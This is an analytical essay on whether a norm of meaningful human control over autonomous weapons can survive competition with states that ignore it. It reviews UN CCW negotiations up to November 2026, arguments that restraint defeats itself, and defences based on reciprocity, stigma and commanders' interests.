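# Whether a rule of human control over weapons can survive military competition with states that ignore it

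## What a rule of human control is and who has accepted it

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. A drone that flies to an area, finds a tank with its own software and dives on it is autonomous, while a drone that a pilot steers onto the tank by video link is not. For more than a decade, governments, lawyers and campaigners have discussed whether people should keep effective control over the use of lethal force, and many of them now expect this of every army. The human control norm is that shared expectation, whether it rests on law, policy or practice.

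Critics doubt the rule on military grounds, because a state that keeps people in the decision may have to fight a state that does not. Ruben Brekelmans, speaking as Dutch defence minister, said that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. In a prisoner's dilemma, two parties would both gain from cooperating, but each has a reason to betray the other. The critics conclude that states will drop the rule or suffer for keeping it.

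### Three grades of human involvement

Military writers usually sort weapons by the part a person plays in the attack. A weapon has a person "in the loop" if it waits for someone to approve each attack, as an armed drone does under a remote pilot. It has a person "on the loop" if it attacks by itself while someone watches and can stop it. Many warships carry guns that, in automatic mode, shoot down incoming missiles this way. The person is "out of the loop" if the weapon completes the attack alone. The Israeli Harpy, a munition that circles over an area until it detects a radar and then dives on it, has worked this way for decades.

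A human-supervised weapon is one whose attacks a person must approve (in the loop) or can watch and stop in time (on the loop). The automatic ship's gun is therefore both human-supervised and autonomous. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) quotes the 2023 version of the Pentagon's policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, which counts a weapon as autonomous if it can "select and engage targets without further operator input after activation", even if an operator can override it. So when a government admits to having autonomous weapons, it may mean a missile-defence gun or a drone that hunts soldiers.

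Diplomats have settled on a similar core definition. States in the UN's weapons talks work through a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from December, provisionally describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a person stepping in. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries agreed in September 2026 on a text defining these weapons.

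A person who is formally in the loop may still have little control over a weapon. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, points out that human attention loses its value when a system reacts faster than anyone can follow, as missile defences must, or when almost nothing happens, such as while an underwater vehicle crosses an ocean at a few knots. Devitt proposes making the human decision earlier. Commanders would test a system in simulation, slowed down or speeded up until they could follow it, and then specify in an "advance control directive" what it may do, much as patients leave instructions for their future medical care. Others insist that a person must be able to intervene during the attack.

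### Meaningful human control

The phrase that dominates the debate, "meaningful human control", came from Article 36, a small British campaign group that called in 2013 for such control over individual attacks. The group is named after the article of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to review the legality of new weapons. It included the word "meaningful" because someone who presses a button each time a light comes on is in the loop, but knows nothing about the target and has no real chance to refuse.

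Two definitions of human control recur, one based on supervision and the other on responsibility. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, emphasizes supervision. In Devitt's summary, it wants effective human oversight with timely intervention and deactivation, and a ban on autonomous weapons that select people as targets. Devitt emphasizes responsibility, arguing that people have meaningful control when they are morally and legally answerable for the decisions they make with a machine. The two definitions overlap in practice. The ICRC's legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that the commander stays accountable for the lawful use of force, because "You cannot hold a machine accountable for a violation of the law."

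### Treaty, policy and habit

States can write a rule of human control into a treaty, which legally binds those that join. No such treaty exists for autonomous weapons. International humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought, applies to them as to any other weapon, and some governments argue that it is sufficient.

A rule of human control can also be a national policy, which is an order that a government gives its own forces. The best-known example is Directive 3000.09. A government can adopt or rewrite such a policy without other countries' consent.

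Finally, the norm can exist as a habit, with or without a document behind it. Officers keep people in the decision because they distrust the software or because they trained that way. For now the habit is fairly strong. NPR reported in November 2026 that humans remain in control of the drones now killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, "albeit very remotely". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflict zones but have not been widely rolled out. Unlike a treaty or policy, a habit can fade unit by unit without any government announcing a change, or even deciding on one.

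### What it would mean for the norm to survive

People who argue over whether the norm can survive are often talking about different things.

A rule of human control survives in words if states keep professing it by voting for resolutions, repeating its wording in their doctrine and denying that they break it. Such statements are easy to make, but other states can hold a government to them.

A rule of human control survives in combat if armed forces obey it even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage, such as when the radio link is jammed or enemy drones arrive faster than operators can look at them. The rule can remain in official policy for years after forces stop obeying it in combat. An army could keep its policy unchanged while its operators' checks shrink to a glance.

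A norm of human control reaches outsiders if it restrains states that never accepted it. A government that has signed nothing may hold back because it fears condemnation, the loss of a supplier, or retaliation in kind. The norm could also fail to restrain outsiders while the states that accepted it keep the rule, even against an opponent who ignores it, and this is the situation critics have in mind.

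Votes and statements in New York and Geneva are evidence about survival in words. They also show which states would be the outsiders.

### From expert meetings to the vote of October 2026

The main forum for the subject is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties. Its working rules are in protocols, which are in effect small treaties attached to the convention. The five in force cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among other things. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts that experts met informally on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and that the parties then set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). In December 2021, at a review conference held periodically to assess the whole convention, the parties failed to agree on opening negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots military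 powers stymie ban* (2021) blamed the major military powers.

In 2023 the parties gave the experts the more modest task of formulating, "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group produced successive drafts under a Dutch chair, and support for negotiating on that basis grew. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), from Automated Decision Research, a monitoring project on autonomous weapons, counts 46 supporting states at the end of 2025 and 76 by 4 September 2026. Seventy of the 76 were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's later remarks to delegates.

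In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons in a committee of the UN General Assembly, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition campaigning for a treaty. The committee vote creates no legal duty, and a state can vote yes without accepting any limit on its own forces.

Fewer states support a rule as the commitment becomes firmer. Automated Decision Research counts 130 states that have at some time favoured a legally binding instrument. That number must include states outside the CCW, since the convention has only 128 parties and several of them are opposed. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters at the mid-point of the November conference, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Opposition is also more common among the states that speak most. Russia spoke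 most often at the experts' March 2026 session. Of the 26 most active countries there, Automated Decision Research found that 13 supported a binding instrument, eight did not and five had declared no position.

### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked it to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Global Issues, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that negotiations begin.

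The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can veto a text. Russia vetoed the agenda on the first day. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, and that delegates continued informally to get around the block. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

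The fullest account of the drafting is by Magnus Løvold of Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. By Thursday evening its operative parts were all in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. On Friday the proposal became a "framework protocol", a term that almost nobody in the room could explain. Overnight, to win over Russia and the United States, the majority gave up the word "protocol" and then a presumption that the result would be a protocol. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions",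 and both had been removed by half past three.

The conference agreed on 21 November to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". This wording dropped "negotiate", which would have committed the parties to bargaining over an agreed product; "protocol", which would have made that product a treaty; and "prohibitions and restrictions", Guterres's phrase, which would have fixed its content. An instrument can be a treaty or a declaration, so the parties left its legal force open. Government experts are to report back in 2028.

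This is a small step beyond the 2023 mandate, which covered only the elements of an instrument. The experts are now to write the instrument itself, by a set date. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty, ABC News reported. Any party now has two chances to block the text, first while the experts write it and later when it comes up for adoption as a binding protocol.

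### Where the main states stand

The table gives positions from the conference. Several are second-hand, taken from Stanciuc and from Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarizes the Guardian's report.

| State | Position in November 2026 | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Against binding rules; refused the word "negotiate" | Løvold |
| United States | Against binding rules; for optional guidelines | NPR |
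| Israel | Resisted binding rules | Stanciuc |
| United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Turkey | Resisted binding rules | Stanciuc |
| France | For a document with binding and non-binding parts | Stanciuc |
| Germany | For an "international instrument", not a binding protocol | Stanciuc |
| China, Iran, Ukraine | Supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one | Bot Mutiny |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | Proposed opening negotiations | ABC News |

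Accounts differ on how much Russia and the United States are each to blame. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering in bad faith while American delegates sought consensus. Løvold describes both as gradually weakening the text. These accounts can both be true, because Russia objected so strongly that the United States, which did not want a binding protocol either, never had to cast the blocking vote itself.

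China's position is harder to read. Its reported willingness to accept a protocol puts it nearer to Brazil than to the United States, but both China and the United States declined to sign an international declaration on military AI earlier in 2026, as Newswav noted. On 19 November, while delegates in Geneva were still arguing, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that the two had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). At one point Bessent referred to "any military decisions", but elsewhere he said only that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The narrower version would let a drone pick its own targets once a general had ordered the offensive, which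 falls far short of Article 36's control over individual attacks. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Some campaigners have given up on the CCW. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reports that civil society groups were calling for a process outside it during the last hours of the conference. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the Guardian that states can negotiate such a treaty within 15 months. Willing states could do so without the agreement of Russia or the United States, neither of which would have to join. A treaty would give the rule its strongest legal form, and members' armies would have to follow it even against opponents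 that had not accepted it.

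## The view that restraint defeats itself

Critics doubt that a treaty requiring human control over weapons would protect anyone, since its members would either suffer for obeying it or abandon it. Officials and lawyers in the United States did the most to develop this argument, mainly between 2013 and 2021.

### How its holders put it

Two American law professors, Anderson and Waxman, made an early version of this argument in 2013 in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an essay for Stanford's Hoover Institution. They expected people to give up the decision to fire in small steps. In one of their examples, an armed robot scouts ahead of infantry who are securing a town. The first version of the robot alerts an operator, who decides whether to shoot. The next shoots unless the operator vetoes the attack, and a later one needs the operator's approval only when it calculates a high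 risk to civilians. Because each version differs only a little from the last, they thought states would never agree on where a ban should begin. They also predicted that limits on such weapons would have "little traction among those most likely to develop and use them".

Russia and the United States confirmed that prediction in Geneva in November 2026, as Le Poidevin (2026) had expected in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*. But critics had imagined the United States keeping a treaty while others cheated, and it was one of the two countries that did not want a treaty.

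Anderson and Waxman favored some limits. They proposed that the United States and its allies work out common standards through practice, partly so that adversaries who used unlawful weapons would face greater political and diplomatic consequences.

In March 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, said that the United States might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", as AFP reported in *No plans for killer US military robots... yet* (2016). According to the Daily Herald, he also promised that the United States would "not delegate lethal authority to a machine". In May he asked how the country would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" while American machines were still only helping people, and if the Terminators made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". The analyst Paul Scharre quotes the question in a slide presentation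 (Scharre, in *Ground Robotics*) and calls the problem the Terminator dilemma. Work conceded that the machines might judge badly, but feared that a quick poor decision could beat a slow good one.

Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, had watched an Israeli experiment in which a tank detected incoming fire and aimed its turret at the source by itself, then waited for a person to pull the trigger. "It would take nothing to automate firing back," he said in August 2016, according to Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash War Robots?* (2016). He warned that others would do it and that the United States would have a "fundamental disadvantage" if it did not.

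The analyst Elsa Kania surveyed Chinese-language military writing for *Battlefield Singularity* (2017). She found that some thinkers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, expected a "singularity" in war, a point at which the human mind can no longer keep up with the fighting. Commanders would then supervise their machines without taking part in each decision. Kania thought there would inevitably be situations in which "keeping a human fully in the loop becomes a liability", and that the PLA might object less than the Americans to taking people out of the loop.

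Kania qualified this claim in ways that people who later used the argument often leave out. Chinese commanders are reluctant to delegate even to their own junior officers, so they may not trust software either. The Chinese writers had also taken many of their ideas from American programmes, which they followed closely because they feared falling a generation behind. So each military was partly reacting to the other's plans. Eight years later Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, still judged it impossible to measure accurately how far the PLA had integrated AI into its forces.

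The fullest official statement of this view came in 2021 from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised the president and Congress and had Work as its vice-chair. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its final report, rejected a global ban. The commissioners argued that states could not agree on a definition and that nobody could verify compliance without inspecting the code inside other countries' weapons. They wrote that Russian or Chinese commitments "likely would be empty ones" and that the main effect of a ban would be "to increase pressure on those countries that abide by international law".

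The commissioners still wanted a human commander to authorize the use of such weapons and to answer for the results. They objected to requiring a person to approve every step of every attack, which they thought might push commanders towards less precise, unguided weapons.

### The argument in four premises

Put together, these writers and officials rely on four premises.

1. Weapons that need no person in the decision have military advantages. They decide faster, they keep working when the enemy jams their radio links, and one operator can field more of them.
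2. These advantages are large enough to decide battles between forces that are otherwise well matched.
3. At least one serious rival will take the advantages, whatever it has promised.
4. A state that faces defeat by such a rival will adopt the same weapons or lose.

The evidence for premise 1 is good. Anderson and Waxman point out that ships' missile defences are automatic because people are too slow to deal with several incoming missiles at once. A future fighter aircraft may turn too quickly for anyone to control its weapons by hand. If an enemy can jam or hack the link between pilot and aircraft, one answer is to cut the link and let the aircraft run on its own software. The gain in numbers is less clearly an argument for autonomous attack, because one pilot can already manage several aircraft that fly themselves and still approve each shot. The pilot becomes the bottleneck only when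 many targets appear at the same time. Scharre lists only speed and lost communications as reasons for taking people out of the loop.

Premise 1 also assumes a strict rule, under which a person acts during the attack. General David Perkins, who ran the US Army's training and doctrine, told reporters after Kendall's speech that an artillery shell is already autonomous once it leaves the tube. Officers control it beforehand, by studying where civilians are likely to be and writing rules of engagement, and Perkins expected to do the same for far more autonomous weapons. An army that counts this as human control keeps its speed and its resistance to jamming. Most of the critics' argument therefore applies only to requiring approval or supervision in real time, which the ICRC and many campaigners want.

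Premise 2 is the least secure. Speed is an advantage in missile defence, but it may matter much less in a siege or a long campaign of attrition. BBC's *Biden urged to back AI weapons to counter China and Russia threats* reports that the NSCAI expected AI to "compress decision time frames" until people could not respond quickly enough alone. In 2016, Work held that, at least for the near future, people working with machines would make better decisions than machines alone. Kendall said that Work might be right but wondered "how long it will be true". Evidence on this from combat has only recently begun to appear.

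Events have confirmed premise 3. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut about two years ago, probably the first such deaths, and that similar machines killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Critics had expected a ruthless authoritarian power to go first, but the drones at Bakhmut belonged to Ukraine, a democracy fighting off an invasion. That fits premise 4 better than it fits the idea that one side has scruples and the other does not.

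### Losing, giving way and disarming the scrupulous

Critics draw three different conclusions from these premises, often in the same paragraph. The conclusions need different support, and two of them conflict.

The disadvantage claim is that the restrained side loses. It needs premises 1 to 3 and assumes that the restrained state keeps its rule to the end. Kendall's speech was mostly about this claim, but it mixed the disadvantage of keeping a person in the decision with that of caring about civilians. As Kendall said, an enemy who worries less about civilians can "make decisions more quickly". Anderson and Waxman similarly write that "autonomous and unlawful is easy", while a lawful autonomous weapon for the hardest environments is difficult to build. A law-abiding army that gave up human control would still be slower than an enemy who shot without checking for civilians.

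Kendall's tank is also a problem for the claim that restraint puts a state at a disadvantage. If automating the last step takes "nothing", a state loses little by waiting. It can build a weapon that does everything except fire, keep the rule, and change the software when it has to. Critics reply that armies cannot switch so fast. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that a promise always to keep a human in the loop will constrain the development of military AI, and that the United States should build effective autonomous weapons first and negotiate about them later from a position of strength. The restrained state's potential loss then depends on how long it needs to test the weapons and train its troops to use them.

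The instability claim is that a state will drop the rule when pressed, so its promise to follow the rule is worthless. This depends on the version of premise 4 in which governments would rather break the rule than lose a war. The other three premises need not be true, as long as governments believe them. A government that overrates autonomous weapons, or wrongly thinks its enemy has them, will abandon the rule just as fast as one that has judged correctly. The rule could therefore collapse even if the weapons gave no real advantage.

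American officials have accepted that restraint may put them at a disadvantage but rejected the view that it defeats itself. After Kendall's speech, a Pentagon spokesman told Breaking Defense that Kendall had never suggested changing US policy and had only warned that American care for civilians "might work to our disadvantage". The army's undersecretary, Patrick Murphy, said that protecting people was "not something we're going to compromise". They said so in peacetime, when it required no sacrifice. But a promise that will break under pressure isn't necessarily worthless. It may fail in a war for national survival yet hold through years of peace and smaller wars, and it can spare people in all of them.

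The selection claim is that the rule disarms only scrupulous states. Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor at West Point, and Colonel Christopher Korpela make this claim in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Stop the "Stop the Killer Robot" Debate*. They write that a ban binds only the states that join it, and that those states lose access to a technology that "could be decisive in a future conflict". The NSCAI makes the same claim in its remark about pressure on law-abiding countries. The claim needs premise 3 and a difference in character between states, so that some keep their word even when it puts them at a disadvantage while others do not. It does not need premise 2, since even a small handicap would fall on the wrong countries.

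The selection claim and the instability claim cannot both be true of the same state at the same time. The rule disarms democracies only if they keep it under pressure, whereas the instability claim says they abandon it as soon as it hurts. If they do keep it, their promise was worth something. Critics can reconcile the two claims by applying one to peacetime and the other to war. In peacetime the scrupulous state buys and trains according to the rule, and when war comes it breaks the rule anyway, late and with weapons that nobody has tested properly. The NSCAI worried about this kind of haste, expecting competition to push states to field "new and untested systems". In this form the critique is plausible, and the rule delays the state's use of such weapons, which may or may not lose it the war.

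### The duty to defend

A government sends soldiers into danger and forbids its citizens to raise their own armies, so some critics argue that it owes both the best defence it can provide. On this view, if it holds back a weapon that would have saved some of them, those people die for its principles. Work put this harshly in an interview with Breaking Defense (2019), accusing ban campaigners of being "willing to sacrifice the lives of American servicemen and women" to prevent a weapon that might never exist. Kendall asked why the army still sends people with rifles down trails to find the enemy. A remotely controlled robot could walk down the trail too, so keeping those soldiers out of danger does not require giving up human control over the decision to use force.

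A second moral argument concerns everyone whom war endangers, including civilians on the enemy's side. In *Armed Robots*, published in The New Republic, Anderson and Waxman argue that automation may reduce the harm of war and that it would be "morally wrong not to seek such gains." Their Hoover essay addresses the worry that safer weapons would make leaders more willing to fight. They write that withholding protection from soldiers and civilians for that reason treats them as hostages. The NSCAI made a similar argument. Dastin and Dave (2021), in *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*, reported the phrase "moral imperative" from its deliberations, and its final report predicted that better target recognition could reduce mistaken attacks.

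The two arguments can support opposite conclusions. The second would hold even if no rival existed, but it supports only machines that are more careful than people. Work's fast but bad Terminators would fail that test. A government could justify them only by its duty to its own side, and every army formally accepts limits on that duty. Soldiers may not shoot prisoners, or flatten an inhabited village to avoid the danger of searching it. Campaigners think that letting a machine decide to kill should be forbidden too. Anderson and Waxman disagree, because they judge a weapon by how reliably it behaves and consider it secondary whether a person or a machine decides.

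It is also unclear which policy defends citizens best. Mary Wareham, then coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Reuters that the commission's focus on competing with China and Russia "only serves to encourage arms races". The commissioners themselves warned that unchecked use of autonomous weapons could accidentally escalate conflicts. If these warnings are right, a government might protect its people better by agreeing to limit such weapons than by building them, provided that its rivals kept the agreement. Critics deny that rivals would keep it, which is premise 3.

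### Whether the argument proves too much

The argument about autonomous weapons applies equally well to poison gas: gas kills, some ruthless state will use it, and its victims will have to respond in kind or lose. Yet the ban on gas has lasted, despite some breaches. Anderson and Waxman themselves say that it survived through the twentieth century "with very considerable effectiveness". Since the argument implies that such a ban could not last, it must have a false premise, at least when applied to gas.

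Critics answer that armies gave up a weapon they did not much want, because gas was of little military use. Masks and suits protect trained troops, the wind can blow the gas back, and an attacker who uses it has to cross poisoned ground. Bans on weapons that brought a large advantage have held up less well. Anderson and Waxman cite submarines and military aircraft, on which legal prohibitions eroded until only rules about their use remained. Hill and Gerras (2024), in *Beyond Belief*, an essay from the US Army War College, say that moral objections have a "dismal record" of stopping the development of terrible weapons, and that people do better at governing them once they have spread.

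This is a reasonable answer, but it narrows the critique to the claim that competition defeats limits on weapons that give a large advantage. The critique then depends on premise 2. Critics also need a way to measure a weapon's usefulness without relying on whether the limit on it held. If they call gas useless because armies stopped using it, and submarines useful because the prohibitions on them collapsed, no case could count against their view.

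The NSCAI made an exception for nuclear weapons. It urged the United States to declare that only people may authorize their use, and to seek the same pledge from Russia and China. The commissioners admitted that nobody could verify such pledges, but thought they could still be stabilizing, because a state that trusts its rivals not to automate their launch decisions has less reason to automate its own. Yet they expected the same two governments not to keep their promises about other autonomous weapons. These positions are consistent only if a state has much less to gain from a machine that can launch nuclear missiles than from one that attacks tanks.

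## The view that the rule can hold although some ignore it

Defenders of the human control norm think the rule can hold as long as most states, most of the time, lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. They reject the assumption that a rule fails once a serious rival breaks it, which underlies the argument that restraint defeats itself.

Many who hold this view grant that the weapons are useful. Frank Sauer, a researcher at the German armed forces' university in Munich, belongs to a committee of academics that helped found the campaign for a treaty. In *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), he calls the military value of weapon autonomy exceptionally high and describes the diplomatic climate as an "arms control winter". He still argues that a rule is feasible, and that the long-term dangers outweigh the military gains even for the great powers.

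### Whether autonomous weapons are inevitable

In *Banning Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the American law professor O'Connell rejects some critics' argument that states should adapt the law to autonomous weapons because the weapons will come whatever the law says. O'Connell replies that this argument is as old as weapons research and has done harm, helping push states into accepting the bombing of undefended cities and later drone strikes far from any battlefield. If states agreed on a ban and some deployed the weapons anyway, O'Connell writes, those states would be lawbreakers, and the novelty of the technology would be no defence. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), a reply to sixteen objections to a ban, adds that opponents of the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions often said they would never be possible.

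Calling autonomous weapons "inevitable" can mean that some army will use them, as Ukraine already has with its drones at Bakhmut, or that every army will have to. O'Connell has a good answer to the first prediction, because a rule can survive breaches if other states keep treating them as breaches. But that doesn't show that a state at war with a lawbreaker can safely keep the rule, which depends partly on how much the state must give up to comply.

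### Requiring control instead of banning a weapon

The campaign against killer robots began by asking for a ban on a kind of weapon, as earlier campaigns had done with landmines. Sauer (2016), in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, also argued for a ban, but he later changed his approach. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, compared the campaign with the successful ones against blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines, and concluded that it was copying a strategy that did not suit autonomous weapons.

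Unlike mines, which a treaty can describe and inspectors can count, autonomy is a capacity that software can add to almost any weapon. Nobody can tell by looking at a drone whether a person has to approve its attacks. Rosert and Sauer therefore argue that states should accept a duty to keep meaningful human control over selecting and attacking targets, whatever weapon they use.

The duty's demands depend on the target and the surroundings. Sauer gives the example of a frigate on the open sea whose defences run autonomously for short periods and fire only at incoming anti-ship missiles. He counts this as human control because people designed the system for that one task and decided when to switch it on. For a tank with an AI-aided gun in a city, however, a person who understands the situation would have to fire every shell.

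The duty restricts armies less than a ban on everything autonomous would, because defence against incoming missiles and shells can stay automated. Machine speed is needed most there, and Sauer sees no humanitarian objection to a machine that destroys munitions and saves soldiers' lives. Under the duty, the Israeli tank that Kendall described could shoot down an approaching missile by itself, but a person would have to decide whether to fire at the soldiers who launched it.

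Human Rights Watch also exempted missile defences, calling them "automatic" because they run through a programmed sequence in a structured environment. Sauer points out that engineers have no agreed line between automatic and autonomous machines, and instead asks what the weapon attacks. The two positions have since moved closer. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that by 2025 Human Rights Watch wanted to prohibit weapons that lack meaningful human control or target people, and to regulate the rest.

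A duty to keep weapons under human control is harder to police than a ban. Sauer admits that no single standard of control fits every weapon, and suggests that governments work through case studies together before writing minimum standards for design and use. Human Rights Watch warned in 2016 that under regulation somebody would have to judge each use, and that armies go beyond what they are permitted to do. Defenders of cluster munitions used to say that an army could lawfully drop them on a lone target in a desert, but armies used them in populated areas in Iraq in 2003 and in Lebanon in 2006.

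### Reciprocity between rivals

An army may leave the decision to attack to people because it expects the enemy to do the same, and expects the enemy to stop if its own side stops. This works when each side can notice and respond if the other breaks the rule, and when the response would harm the side that broke it first more than the breach helped that side.

Sauer's strongest evidence suggests that the gain from autonomous weapons would not last long. Autonomy is mostly software, which people can copy or steal at almost no cost, and most of the innovation comes from civilian companies and universities. He thinks it highly unlikely that any country could keep a monopoly, as the United States once did with stealth technology. He bases his estimate of how fast the weapons would spread on armed drones. When he wrote, 38 countries had armed drones and 12 had carried out strikes with them, as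 had armed groups such as Hezbollah and the Houthis. A state that goes first would soon face the same weapons, and weaker opponents could use cheap swarms to threaten forces previously out of their reach. Sauer concludes that restraint is in the great powers' "genuine self-interest", especially because fast machines might escalate a clash before anyone could stop them.

But the same spread makes reciprocity harder to maintain. Two rivals can watch each other and respond in kind, but a state with several enemies gets no protection from the others by holding back against one. An enemy can also hide an autonomous mode in its software until war begins. And an army that may lose its capital this month has little reason to care what weapons its enemy will field next year.

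### Reputational cost with allies and the public

A state that breaks the rule may lose the trust of allies, buyers for its weapons or support at home. Even the critics rely on this to some extent, since Anderson and Waxman wanted common standards partly so that violators would face political consequences.

O'Connell makes a historical argument for this view. During the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union broke the law on the use of force, they generally lied about the facts without challenging the law itself. They claimed that the governments concerned had consented to interventions in Hungary, Vietnam, Czechoslovakia, Afghanistan and Grenada. A government has no reason to lie unless it expects the truth to harm it. Still, the interventions went ahead, so although the expected harm affected what the two powers said, it is harder to show that it affected what they did.

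Breaking the rule harms a state's reputation in a way that matters to it only if the breach becomes known and someone the state needs objects. Keeping a weapon secret has a drawback, since an army can hardly advertise it abroad while denying that it exists. But an autonomous mode is easier to hide than an invasion, because it may be one setting on a drone that the army flies openly.

Polls suggest that many people would object. In surveys for the campaign, opposition to such weapons worldwide rose from 56% in 2016 to 61% in 2018. It stood at 52% in the United States, 59% in China and 60% in Russia. Human Rights Watch cites a 2013 survey in which 68% of Americans with a view were opposed, as were 73% of those on active military duty.

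These answers may not hold in a war. In survey experiments that the political scientist Michael Horowitz published in 2016, Americans became more willing to support autonomous weapons when they learned that other countries were developing them. The rule would need public support in that same situation. A government that controls its press or is already under heavy sanctions also has less to lose by ignoring the rule.

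### Stigma

Stigma attaches to the weapon itself, so it can put pressure on a state that has promised nothing. The standard account is the political scientist Richard Price's *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). Price argued that the nature of gas could not explain why armies came to shun it but kept high explosives and fire, which can kill just as cruelly, so he looked to its history. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, states renounced shells designed to spread asphyxiating gas, before any army had used them in battle. When armies used gas on a huge scale in the First World War, many people therefore saw a violation of a rule where they might have seen one more new weapon. Later users tended to deny it, and others reaffirmed the rule by condemning them.

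This kind of stigma requires a category that people can recognise, and it must take hold before the weapon becomes ordinary. ABC News reported in November 2026 that many advocates wanted quick action because they feared AI weapons would become too commonplace to regulate. Stigma fades if breaches pass without protest, or if people start to sort uses of the weapon into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

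Human Rights Watch wanted an absolute ban largely because it expected one to produce the most stigma, enough to influence states and armed groups outside the treaty. Sauer's proposal, a duty with different standards for frigates and tanks, is easier for armies to accept, but its drawback is that it gives the public no single thing to abhor. Autonomous weapons are hard to stigmatise anyway, because a person killed by an autonomous drone looks no different from one killed by a piloted drone, whereas gas leaves recognisable injuries.

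The argument campaigners use also matters. Many call autonomous weapons indiscriminate because they cannot tell civilians from combatants. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, warn that this argument makes the weapons acceptable once they can tell the difference. They would put human dignity first. In Sauer's account, an algorithm violates dignity by reducing its victim to a data point, even if the victim is a soldier and a lawful target. Better software would not remove this objection, and Sauer cites survey data suggesting that it moves the public more than legal worries or the fear of escalation. The objection is hard to limit to autonomous weapons, though. An artillery crew that shells a distant trench knows nothing about the people in it either, and few campaigners want to ban artillery.

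### Commanders' interest in weapons they can direct and recall

Officers have their own reasons to want control, whatever their enemies do. A weapon that attacks the wrong target wastes ammunition, may kill friendly troops and can ruin a plan. Sauer notes that even good software contains 0.1 to 0.5 errors per thousand lines, so a system with millions of lines, such as the F-35 fighter, contains thousands of errors. Engineers cannot fix a single fault in a machine-learning system as they can in ordinary code. Enemies will also try to deceive the weapon. In 2011 Iran apparently captured a self-navigating American drone by feeding it false satellite positions. Without a person to notice that something is wrong and stop, a whole fleet may repeat the same mistake.

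Sauer thinks the controllability of weapons is arguably already a "proto-norm". He takes Directive 3000.09 as a sign that the US government sees the danger, and he reads the Chinese phrase "battlefield singularity" as a term for something to fear.

This motive is the hardest for a rival to destroy because it depends on neither a treaty nor the enemy's cooperation. But it lasts only if the weapons stay unreliable and officers notice. Officers may come to trust a system that works most of the time, and Sauer himself warns of automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it. A commander may also tolerate many errors from a cheap drone over a stretch of front with no civilians or friendly troops.

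The military reason for human control also supports a looser rule than campaigners want. Officers need weapons to behave predictably, and the control in advance that Devitt and General Perkins describe might be enough for that. Human Rights Watch answers that programmers cannot foresee how complex software will act in every situation, so control at the design stage leaves too much to chance. If software becomes predictable enough, the military reason for keeping a person in each attack weakens, and the rule has to rest mainly on the moral one.

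### How a treaty can reach states that refuse it

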